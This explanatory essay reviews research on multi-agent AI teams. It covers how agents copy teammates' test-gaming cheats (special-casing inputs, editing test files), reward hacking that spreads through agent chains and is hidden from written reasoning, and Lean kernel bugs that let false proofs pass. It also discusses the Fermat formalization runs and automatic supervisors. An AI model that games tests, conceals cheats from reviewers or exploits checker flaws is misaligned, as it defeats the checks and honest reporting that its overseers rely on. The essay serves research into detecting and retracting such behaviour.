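The agents worked on programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), each with one test that expects a wrong answer. Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers, and a test expects 7 for the list 3, 3. A correct program fails that test, and the obvious way to pass is to add a special rule for that list. The instructions forbade special rules and any tampering with the tests. An agent that could not finish within the rules was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why.

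Vaid counted a submission as cheating if it passed the faulty test by naming particular test inputs, adjusting a value against the rules or changing the test file. Software flagged suspected cases, and language models confirmed or cleared them with the experimental group hidden. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest.

Agents in a team could also open a shared record, a file with the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so the software labelled honest work "rejected" and cheats "accepted". In most experiments Vaid planted a record containing a cheat and changed one detail at a time, such as the label.

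Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, far fewer than the 94% that did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

### A rejected cheat still spreads

In the test closest to a retraction, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record labelled as accepted. Copying fell to 68% among agents who saw the same record with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalized.

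Some of the 68% would probably have cheated without any example. In another experiment with the same model, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and a single accepted cheat raised this to 96%. If the same baseline applies here, the audit line undid a little over half of the example's influence (28 of 52 percentage points).

Most agents also copied a cheat that had been labelled "rejected" from the start. Vaid then replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat, so a moderator who looked only at the reviewer's decisions would wrongly think the problem was solved.

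Smaller edits to the record did less. When a heading described the record as for information only, copying by the model GPT-4.1 fell from 86% to 80%. A note stating that the test was faulty worked better, roughly halving copying by GPT-4.1, to 44%, and by GPT-5.6 Terra, to 32%. But GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, still copied the cheat 81% of the time, down from 95%. Such a note still seems worth including in a retraction, since it gives agents a reason why the result never counted.

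### Permission and method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may show the agent that the team tolerates cheating. It may also show the agent how to pass the faulty test, which its own correct code has failed.

To test whether permission alone leads agents to cheat when they have no cheat to copy, Vaid gave single agents an empty record and one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The same sentence accounts for much of the cheating in live teams, where 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything.

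Seeing a method can also lead agents to use it, even without any sign that it is allowed. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat as an anonymous, unlabelled snippet, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Some agents also copied cheats that had been rejected, which suggests the same thing.

The audit experiment changed only the permission, not the method, so the drop from 96% to 68% is good evidence that permission matters. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out what drove a choice. Vaid also used a probe, a measure trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity, to look for signs of permission in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat unlabelled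 scored 0.35. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so this result adds only a little evidence.

This distinction explains why relabelling is not enough. A moderator can withdraw permission to use the code by changing its label, but the working code is still in the file for anyone who wants it.

### Removing every copy

Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. The nearest evidence, on false claims, comes from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026). The study used logs from agents that scheduled meetings through shared message boards, where hostile agents had claimed that one participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases, an agent believed the claim. Chidichimo asked the same agents the question again, varying which messages were removed from the conversation.

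| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The one whose removal mattered most | 50% |
| A random selection, as many as the analysis chose | 41% |
| The group that the analysis chose | 2% |

The group was chosen by measuring how strongly a model favoured the false answer with different combinations of messages present. Removing one message had little effect because the hostile agents had repeated themselves. If any one of three messages is enough to convince an agent, deleting one leaves two that still work, so each looks harmless when only that message is removed. Of the 220 cases, 188 had this kind of redundancy. A moderator who deletes only the message where an error began will probably change very little.

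A second test was closer to Vaid's because it involved breaking a rule. Agents configuring software had to keep a security log on, and in 485 cases they had talked one another into switching it off. When Chidichimo removed the chosen messages and asked again, the share of agents that switched it off fell from 98% to 9%. Correct decisions about whether to release the software rose from 20% to 79%.

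The analysis identifies the information that supports a decision, whether the decision is right or wrong. In a game where players vote to expel impostors, removing that information also cut correct votes from 92% to 54%. Someone therefore has to establish that a claim is false before using the analysis to erase it.

Neither test shows that removal would work as well on a cheat. A false claim stops influencing agents when nobody repeats it, but an agent that keeps failing a faulty test still has a reason to look for a way round it. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated when the record showed only six honest teammates whose code had all failed, while none cheated when the record was empty. Deleting the cheats would leave a record much like the one with six failures, so the moderator has to repair the test as well.

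Deleting an entry from a shared file also leaves it in the contexts of agents that have already read it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deleting a message as removing it together with every later message it influenced. This covers more than the results that formally use a withdrawn one, and would include copied methods such as the DeepMind trick.

### Removing the agent that started it

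Moderators can suspend the agent that first cheated, but the code it wrote can still influence other agents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they learned to fool the software that runs tests, for example by adding a settings file that makes it report failures as passes. They then showed the resulting code to other models. In some experiments, they passed work down a chain of agents in which only the first saw the original cheating model's code and each later agent saw its predecessor's.

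On hard problems, the cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, code comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive. The cheat also spread through shared memory and written plans, so a moderator who searched only the code would have missed some of it.

Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat should grow:

R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of teammates' programs that each agent sees, θ is the chance that an agent cheats on an attempt when exactly one of those programs is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes when none of them is. While cheats are rare, their share of the accepted work is multiplied by about R at each step. With k = 5 and θ = 0.05, R is 0.5 if an agent passes half its problems, and the cheat dies out. If the problems are harder and it passes only one in ten, R is 2.5 and the cheat spreads.

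The formula assumes that agents see a random sample of accepted work and never invent the cheat themselves, though Vaid's agents plainly did invent it. It still suggests that a cleanup has to be most thorough on hard problems, where a single copy that the moderator overlooked may be enough for the cheat to spread again. On easy problems, honest solutions will dilute an overlooked copy.

Vaid also cites *When verification becomes a training signal*, a 2026 workshop paper by Muralimohan and colleagues. In that study too, reward hacking passed between agents after the researchers induced one of them to cheat.

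### When a clean history misleads

The case for deletion looks strong if the bad work existed only as text. But if an agent has changed something, such as a database or a set of files, it needs to know about the change to deal with it.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents at 319 points where one had entered a wrong value into a plan. They edited the agent's history, left the wrong value in the plan and let another model continue. They then counted how many of the next few entries ended up correct.

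| History given to the next model | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a true note naming the error and the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

Rewriting the history to contain the right value led to worse results than leaving it unedited. One plausible reason is that a model does not revisit an entry that looks finished, but this cannot fully explain the loss, since most of it occurred on other entries.

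In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues restored a database to its state before an agent wrote to it, much as a moderator might undo an agent's change. The next model completed 28% of its tasks when the history still contained the message confirming the write, and 45% when it contained a message that the write had failed. They also tried the opposite mismatch, leaving the write in place with a message that it had failed. In tasks where the write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again 51% of the time, compared with 4% when the message was true.

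So a moderator who rolls back a file also has to correct the agents' notes about it, and deleting the notes still leaves the file to deal with. The experiments involved single agents taking over from one another, not whole teams, but a team has more copies of the history that could be wrong.

Keeping a failed attempt in a model's context can help the model respond correctly. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) includes some errors that could not be fixed, such as a missing permission, where the right response was to stop and tell the user. Llama models often failed to stop when the software deleted the failed attempt and left only a note about it. Keeping the attempt and adding the same note after it avoided this. Woo and colleagues also cite work on very small models, which repeated a failed call most often when they retried from a context with no trace of it.

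A record of a failed call is worth keeping as a warning, even though the advice is to delete a cheat, because an agent gains nothing by repeating the failed call but could pass the test by repeating the cheat. I expect that replacing the cheat with a true description, such as "this result was false and the test that passed it has been repaired", would keep most of the warning without the working code, though nobody has tested that wording.

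### Starting with a fresh agent

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record, so the only cheat available to them was whatever remained from the first problem.

| How the second problem began | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated after an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The earlier cheat more than doubled the rate in the same conversation. Most of that effect disappeared with a fresh agent, and chance alone could produce a seven-point gap with 168 agents in each group. This is the study's best evidence for restarting with new agents instead of correcting the old ones.

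A restart also has a limit, because a new agent can come up with the same trick on its own. About a third of the agents cheated without an example to copy, because they still faced a test that no correct program could pass.

Notes can also carry an error across, depending on what they contain. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two older Gemini models ambiguous requests, clarified them a turn later, and scored how much of the mistaken first reading survived in the answer. About twice as much survived in code as in prose, probably because an early assumption shapes how the parts of a program fit together. Replacing the conversation with a summary raised the score from 0.177 to 0.228, and most of the summaries presented an open question as settled.

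In a small follow-up, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. The measured residue fell from 0.100 to zero, but only 27.5% of the answers succeeded, up from 17.5%. The instruction takes little effort and is worth trying before a full restart. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests restarting once further corrections no longer change what an agent does, for example when it keeps editing files chosen under an abandoned plan. It also warns that an inaccurate summary produces "a cleaner version of the same error".

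Giving the new agent no notes would avoid this, but the agent would need more steps. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had others take over. With only the files, a successor running on the model Qwen needed a median of 99 steps. It needed 41 with the predecessor's full log, and 55 with structured notes listing the changed files, the tests already run and the remaining doubts.

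Structured notes are also easier for a moderator to correct. They added roughly 2,800 characters (about 450 words) to the successor's instructions, while the log added about 80,000 characters. A person can read the notes in two minutes and remove the withdrawn result, but the log is too long for anyone to do this in practice.

### Warnings work before acceptance

When the record showed a cheat without labelling it as one, 54 of 84 agents copied it. A chat message from an honest teammate, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut that to 18. A message from the agent that had cheated, recommending its own approach, made no difference (53 of 84), so the agents did not simply follow whatever the chat contained.

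In another experiment, the same warning was much less effective when the cheat it described was labelled as accepted. After that warning 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid concludes that a warning has to reach the team before the system accepts the work. This is reasonable, but the experiment varied the label, not when the warning arrived. The conclusion also fits the DeepMind run, where agents protested about proofs that the grader had already accepted.

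A second warning nearly eliminated the cheating. With one cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. These cheats were all unlabelled, so it is unclear whether a second warning would help once the system has accepted the work.

Vaid also tried warnings in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw its six neighbours' previous code, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted correct code. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the figure after three rounds was 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest, so a moderator who finds one cheating agent should check its neighbours first.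 On a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, so an outbreak also depends heavily on the task.

### Models differ, and their ranking changes

About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. In repeats of the main comparison, an accepted cheat raised cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, though by different amounts. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

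Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test, so it had noticed the problem and was not just failing to work out how to cheat.

Anthropic's models are not immune. When Hu and colleagues showed models ten examples of code with the misleading settings file, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's examples came from late in a chain of Gemini agents, it cheated on 25% to 30% of the problems where its first attempt failed and it could try again. A moderator should therefore test the model in use on the kind of work it will do, after letting it fail a few times.

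Vaid's experiments have other limits that matter as much. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An honest mistake in a research project may spread differently, since agents have no particular incentive to accept it.

### An order of work for the moderator

The experiments support a sequence of steps, but nobody has tried the whole sequence on a live team.

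| Step | What researchers tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hold new work unlabelled until a stronger check passes it | Warnings worked far better on unlabelled cheats | That a delay gives warnings time to arrive |
| Send a warning to every agent, then a second one | Two warnings nearly ended copying of an unlabelled cheat | That a moderator's warning works like a teammate's |
| Repair the check and announce the fault | Admitting the fault reduced copying | That the repair removes the remaining temptation |
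| Mark the result as reversed | Copying fell from 96% to 68% | That other kinds of false result respond in the same way |
| Remove every copy from view | Removal nearly ended belief in a repeated false claim | That it also stops a working cheat |
| Leave a true note about any changes still in place | A true note helped single agents recover | That it helps a team |
| Replace the agents that saw the result, and check the notes they pass on | Fresh agents cheated little more than agents with no exposure | That this holds on the same problem, and for errors other than cheating |

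Replacing agents is the most disruptive step, so the moderator should replace only those that saw the withdrawn work. Vaid's agents had to open the record to see a teammate's code, so a log of who opened it would identify most of the agents to replace. The agents' own accounts are a poor substitute for such a log. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, two of the four models trained to cheat nearly always left the cheat out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate.

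## Fermat's Last Theorem formalized twice: a proof checker and a human coordinator

In Vaid's experiments, agents often cheated on a test that no correct program could pass. Mathematicians can give agents a far better test, a computer proof checker. In 2026, two teams of agents running on Anthropic's Claude models wrote proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed this test. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A researcher occasionally directed the first team, and nobody directed the second while it worked.

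### How Lean checks a proof

To formalize a proof, someone writes both the statement and the proof as code in a language such as Lean, which DeepMind's agents also used. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly that statement from a few axioms and from theorems the kernel has already accepted. A proof's writer can mark a gap with the word "sorry", and Lean then flags everything that depends on the gap as incomplete.

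A proof written for people skips obvious steps and cites earlier publications. A formal proof has to include those steps and the cited results, except for what is already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's theorem, published in 1995, is 129 pages long and relies on much earlier work. Its history also supports using a proof checker. According to Anthropic, Wiles presented a first version in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap after two months of checking, and the repair took a year.

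### The attempts that failed

Anthropic's first attempts to formalize the theorem started well, but the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, reports that they also duplicated one another's work. Neither account dates these attempts, so it is unclear how quickly anyone noticed these problems.

The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, or roughly 700,000 lines, excluding generated boilerplate. This figure doesn't show what share of the old work survived. Old proofs are unusually safe to reuse after a restart because Lean can check them again, which it can't do for old plans or progress notes.

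Prove2Me was probably the main reason the later effort succeeded, because the agents had failed by losing track of the project, and the platform keeps track of it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* goes a little too far in concluding that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success. Anthropic also built new software around the agents, and the later effort inherited those lines.

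### A record in which no link can be missing

The unit of work on Prove2Me is a card, which holds one statement and, once the platform has accepted one, its proof. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that a proof may rely on statements nobody has proved yet. Suppose an agent shows that theorem T follows from lemmas L1, L2 and L3 (a lemma is a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one). The three lemmas become separate tasks, and different agents can work on them without loading T. An agent that finds L2 too hard can split it in the same way. Once every lemma is proved, the platform automatically marks T as proved.

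One missing link in a team's record can undo a retraction. Prove2Me prevents missing links because a proof won't compile unless it imports every card it uses. Nobody can edit a published statement either, so the statements a proof relies on can't change after it is written.

An agent can also submit a disproof, a proof that a statement is false. In a smaller project on the platform, one agent's plan relied on a statement that left out a boundary condition. A second agent disproved the statement, and the first posted a corrected version that completed that branch.

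A false statement can waste a lot of work, but it can't make the final theorem false. If L2 is false, the argument "T follows from L2" is still valid, but T stays unproved until someone finds a proof that doesn't rely on L2.

### Eleven days in August

The successful run began on 7 August 2026 with dozens of agents. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. At 10 pm on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement, and the rest of the proof was complete within seconds. The finished tree contained 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean.

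Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Claude chose most of them, so they show what kinds of mistakes the agents caught but not how often the agents missed one.

Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. Lean can't do this for them. It rejects a failed proof whether the statement is true or false, so an agent could keep trying to prove a false statement indefinitely. Checking the statement first is a kind of stopping rule. At 10:10 am on the ninth day, agents found that a statement was false as written. They corrected it and had proved the whole branch by 12:54 pm.

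The reviewers made mistakes too. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had started a proof. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, a colleague's objection led an agent to recheck a lemma it had approved. It had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, and it decided to post a correction. In both cases a second reviewer caught the mistake, which suggests that the duplicated checking was worth the extra work.

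In the early hours of the third day, an agent was working on functions that can be written as infinite series. Its plan relied on the claim that the fractions in each series have denominators below some limit. Another agent pointed out that the claim was false. The first agent worked through an example, 1/(pj + 1), where p is a prime number and j is a standard function of this kind, and found denominators of p, p², p³ and so on without limit. It dropped the route without anyone telling it to, but noted that the statement it had been trying to prove might still be true.

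The agents were much worse at predicting how long tasks would take. One estimated a few days for a lemma whose proof needed a theorem that the project expected to take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan listed the rest of another major theorem as one to three weeks' work, but the agents finished it that night. A step estimated at "weeks" on the tenth day took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an agent had already written the hard part for something else. A moderator who cancelled every task with a long estimate would have cancelled some that took less than a day.

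### What the people did

People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics or Lean. During the run they occasionally encouraged the agents or commented on priorities. Peng, for instance, told them that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and asked them to finish Mazur's theorem soon. A human reviewer also remarked on which of Mazur's arguments the agents had followed.

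Before and after the run, people chose the theorem, abandoned the first way of working, moved the agents to another platform and decided how to check the result. The Next Web leaves out these decisions when it sums up the human input as two sentences. Abandoning the first set-up was probably the most valuable thing any person did. No proof checker could have made that decision, because Lean's output doesn't distinguish a team that has lost its way from one working on something hard.

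The final check also needed planning. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, a person asked in the team's chat whether the whole thing was now formalized. An agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The re-check was needed because the platform had checked each card separately, against only the statements of the cards it relied on. If the proof of A had assumed B and the proof of B had assumed A, both could have passed without either statement being proved.

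The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single project. The build would have failed if any "sorry" remained or if the theorem used any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A tool called comparator then confirmed that the statement matched a reference file and ran the whole proof through the kernel again. Finally, nanoda, a separate program that does the kernel's job, accepted every part.

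### A thousand agents in November

In November Anthropic reported a second run in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). A lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or directions from a researcher. They had ordinary programming tools, a shared code repository and a shared database. Anthropic told the lead to split up the work and the helpers to expect assignments, and let the agents organise the rest themselves.

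According to a Russian press report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead set up five database tables in the first ten minutes of the run, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and gave each one to a group of 16 or 17 helpers.

After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead then set aside 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes and went back to the harder ones. Helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and took them without waiting for the lead.

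The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's argument depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at under 1%. When almost everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the proof of Fermat's theorem 18 minutes later.

If the lead had permanently dropped every task with less than a 1% chance of success, it would have dropped Langlands–Tunnell, and Fermat's theorem with it. Setting the task aside was much better than dropping it or insisting on it from the start. The helpers had easier things to do in the first hour, but by the end they had little else to do, so trying it took almost no time away from other work. A moderator who stops a promising but difficult line of work should likewise write down when to look at it again.

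Anthropic also guarded against stopping too early. During the run, software sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time was left, each encouraging it to continue. This makes sense when Lean will reject any bad proof, but it could do harm in a team whose work nobody can check, because it would reward producing something by the deadline.

### The safeguards

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway that passed requests to the Claude model, the repository and the database. A classifier judged whether each command and file edit was acceptable before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline. Martin justifies combining these measures by saying that no single one is enough to contain a team of agents.

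These safeguards limit what agents can do to other systems but don't evaluate the mathematics. An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still spend a day on a lemma it has no hope of proving.

Separate machines also solved the more ordinary problem of running out of memory, disk space or processing power. A shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs for this reason. Software can detect this kind of failure without human help.

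### Why the second run is not a fair comparison

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and occasional human directions | a lead agent and a shared database |
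| Supplied by Anthropic | the goal, plus lines from the failed attempts | 60 statements, the definitions they use, a one-sentence outline and 47 proved lemmas |

The November team had a different model, many more agents, and much of the planning already done, so we can't conclude from these numbers that the platform and the human coordinator were unnecessary. Choosing definitions and useful intermediate statements is a large part of formalizing a proof. The August agents had to do this themselves, and some of the statements they wrote were false. The November agents received 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved.

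So part of the coordinator's job had moved into the prompt. The run shows that a large team can organise itself for a day when the goal is fixed, the route is known and a checker tests every step. It doesn't show how the team would have done with only the one-line goal. Anthropic would have to run the same model from the same starting material with and without Prove2Me to find out what it contributes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own case studies, where the models and the platform improved at the same time.

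### Is it the right statement?

Lean can check that a proof proves its statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone mistakenly states Fermat's theorem only for values of n that are both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such n exists, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully expressed the intended claim. In DeepMind's run, agents deliberately changed what a statement meant.

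Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to audit because its statement uses only whole numbers, powers and addition. A person can read that one line and ignore the other 29,510 theorems, since a bad definition further down can't change its meaning. Most modern theorems are harder to audit. To check a statement that every curve of a certain type is "modular", a reader would also have to check the definitions of the curve, the type and "modular".

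Prove2Me deals with this by fixing in advance what a person has to read. The person who proposes a project, called its captain, must confirm the main theorem, its definitions and the main intermediate lemmas one at a time. Agents can then add any number of other lemmas. For captains who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original source translates the code back into ordinary mathematics, and the captain compares the translation with the source. In one translation, the agent pointed out that a statement also covered the case n = 0, which a reader of the code could easily have missed. The translating agent can make mistakes too, so the translation makes the audit easier but doesn't replace it.

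Theorem names can also mislead. The August proof contains versions of results by Mazur, Ribet and Wiles that cover only the cases it needs, and its documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

### Was it worth the cost?

The Next Web calculated that the August run's six billion output tokens would have cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, though Anthropic's actual cost was probably lower. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, with £1 million over five years. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles was right, and he says the new proof adds nothing to the mathematics. But he is enthusiastic about its demonstration that agents can now formalize thousands of pages of research in days.

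Whether that justifies the money depends on what the proof is for. The proof is hard to read, and Claude found in its own assessment that about two in five of the theorem statements in the files repeat one from another file word for word. Proving each card separately let many agents work at once, but it also led them to prove the same things more than once. Updating to a newer version of Lean required individual repairs to 19% of the proof files. Mathlib would not accept the code as it stands, and its human reviewers already have about 3,000 open submissions. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether people can read or reuse it, so people who want those qualities have to ask for them and find another way to check for them.

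### Can the checker be wrong?

Lean's kernel had serious bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of anything, but only if a malicious program ran alongside it, and it did not affect the comparator tool.

A second bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean developers say they published a fix within an hour, in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

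This bug could also get past comparator. According to Lean's notes, nanoda did not share the bug but had a different one, and Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to hit two different bugs at once, but less reliably against an agent that deliberately searches for bugs.

Another flaw, this time outside the kernel, became public in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny false proof that Lean's editor marked as correct. The proof used a function that extracts part of a string. Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty string where the compiled program gave the whole text, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. But the proof relied on the compiled program, and this dependence appeared as a fourth item in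 its list of axioms. A moderator should therefore have software inspect that list instead of relying on the editor's tick. The August project did this, and its build would have rejected the false proof.

The kernel bugs are the more serious worry for the Fermat proof. The run began after the July fixes, and the team later moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, whose release notes include the fixes for both bugs. Buzzard also looked for cheating. He compiled the code, ran the standard checking tool, and then had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since an exploit might hide there. The agent found about 100 such lines, which defined a harmless shortcut. Buzzard considers a hack extremely unlikely, partly because the code visibly develops the mathematics that the proof needs.

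### A compiler with only tests to judge it

Most programming projects have no equivalent of Lean. The 16 agents that wrote a C compiler for Carlini in February 2026 had only tests to check their work. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The project took two weeks, cost just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system.

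The agents had no stopping rule. Carlini told them to keep going until the compiler was perfect, and a loop started a new session whenever one ended. One agent accidentally stopped its own loop when it shut down every program of a certain type on its machine.

Near the end of Carlini's project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he built a system that tested each change and blocked any that broke existing code. A Lean proof, by contrast, stays valid however many theorems other agents add, as long as the version of Lean stays the same.

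Carlini also had to step in when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux. He used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of Linux's files and let the agents' compiler build only a random selection. If Linux then worked, the problem was not in the selected files. If it failed, an agent could have GCC build some of those files too and try again. Halving the selection each time would narrow 1,000 files to one in about ten attempts. Different agents could then look for different bugs, although some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler had built both files in a particular pair.

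Carlini wrote almost no instructions about how to build a compiler. Most of the effort went into the tests and other information the agents received, and Carlini kept adding tests after seeing new mistakes. People could leave the checking to Lean in the Fermat runs, but somebody had to keep watching the compiler project to find out what the tests were missing.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites, but the code it produced was slow, and further repairs kept breaking things that worked. It also could not fit one small part of Linux for ordinary PCs into the required 32 kilobytes. Its version took up more than 60, so the agents had the compiler call GCC for that part. Carlini, who had asked for a compiler built from scratch, called this cheating, even though Linux started and the tests passed.

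## Software that supervises agents in place of a person

Carlini had to keep supervising the agents that built the C compiler, because the tests missed some of their mistakes. Several research groups have tried to automate this supervision. An automatic supervisor is a program, usually built around a language model, that monitors agents while they work and can change what they do next. Its task is harder than a proof checker's, because it has to estimate from unfinished work whether the agents are likely to fail.

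### What a supervisor sees and what it can do

Some supervisors read every step an agent takes, and others read only the messages between agents. One mainly checks the model's confidence in the words it generated. Having a large model read everything takes a lot of compute, so designers often add a trigger, a lightweight test that decides when the supervisor looks more closely. The supervisor then chooses from a short list of actions, though no system in this section offers all of them.

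| Action | What happens | What it costs if the supervisor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | the work continues | the error spreads |
| Correct | the supervisor adds advice or replaces faulty information | the agents build on the supervisor's own error |
| Send back | an agent repeats the step | time, and sometimes a right answer |
| Reset | the agents return to an earlier state | the sound work done since then |
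| Halt | the work ends | whatever the team would have found |
| Call a person | the work waits | the person's time, and perhaps their attention to the next call |

### Resetting a confused team

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested whether software can predict a mistake from an agent's uncertainty. In their main test, two agents play a detective game. One knows what the culprit looks like, and the other knows what each suspect looks like. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses somebody. An accusation ends the game, so one confused agent can lose it for both.

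A language model gives every possible next word a probability. When an agent names a suspect, the supervisor measures how widely the model spread its probabilities, partly by calculating their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H is about 0.19 bits if the model assigns a probability of 97% to one suspect and 3% to the other, and 1 bit if it assigns 50% to each. A small classifier, trained on earlier games, combines measures like this with the number of turns played to estimate the team's chance of winning. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the software wipes the conversation and restarts the game.

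Allowing one reset raised the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama-3.1-70B with 14 suspects and two resets. Games took up to 1.9 times as many turns, and part of the gain may have come from having another try, but most of it came from resetting at the right moment. With Qwen, the best trigger raised success from 59.8% to 70.1%, while the worst reached only 62.0% in games of about the same length.

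The software could also reset only the step of the agent that had set off the alarm. Success then fell slightly, to 56.6%, presumably because the faulty information was still in the conversation.

In another test, agents shared a fish stock and discussed after each round how much to catch. The supervisor couldn't put fish back in the lake, so it could only make the agents repeat their last discussion. The share of games in which the stock survived all 12 rounds rose from 35% to 55%. This is the largest gain that Barbi and colleagues report, but it is a difference of about four games out of 20, so it could easily be chance.

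### Looking closely only when something seems wrong

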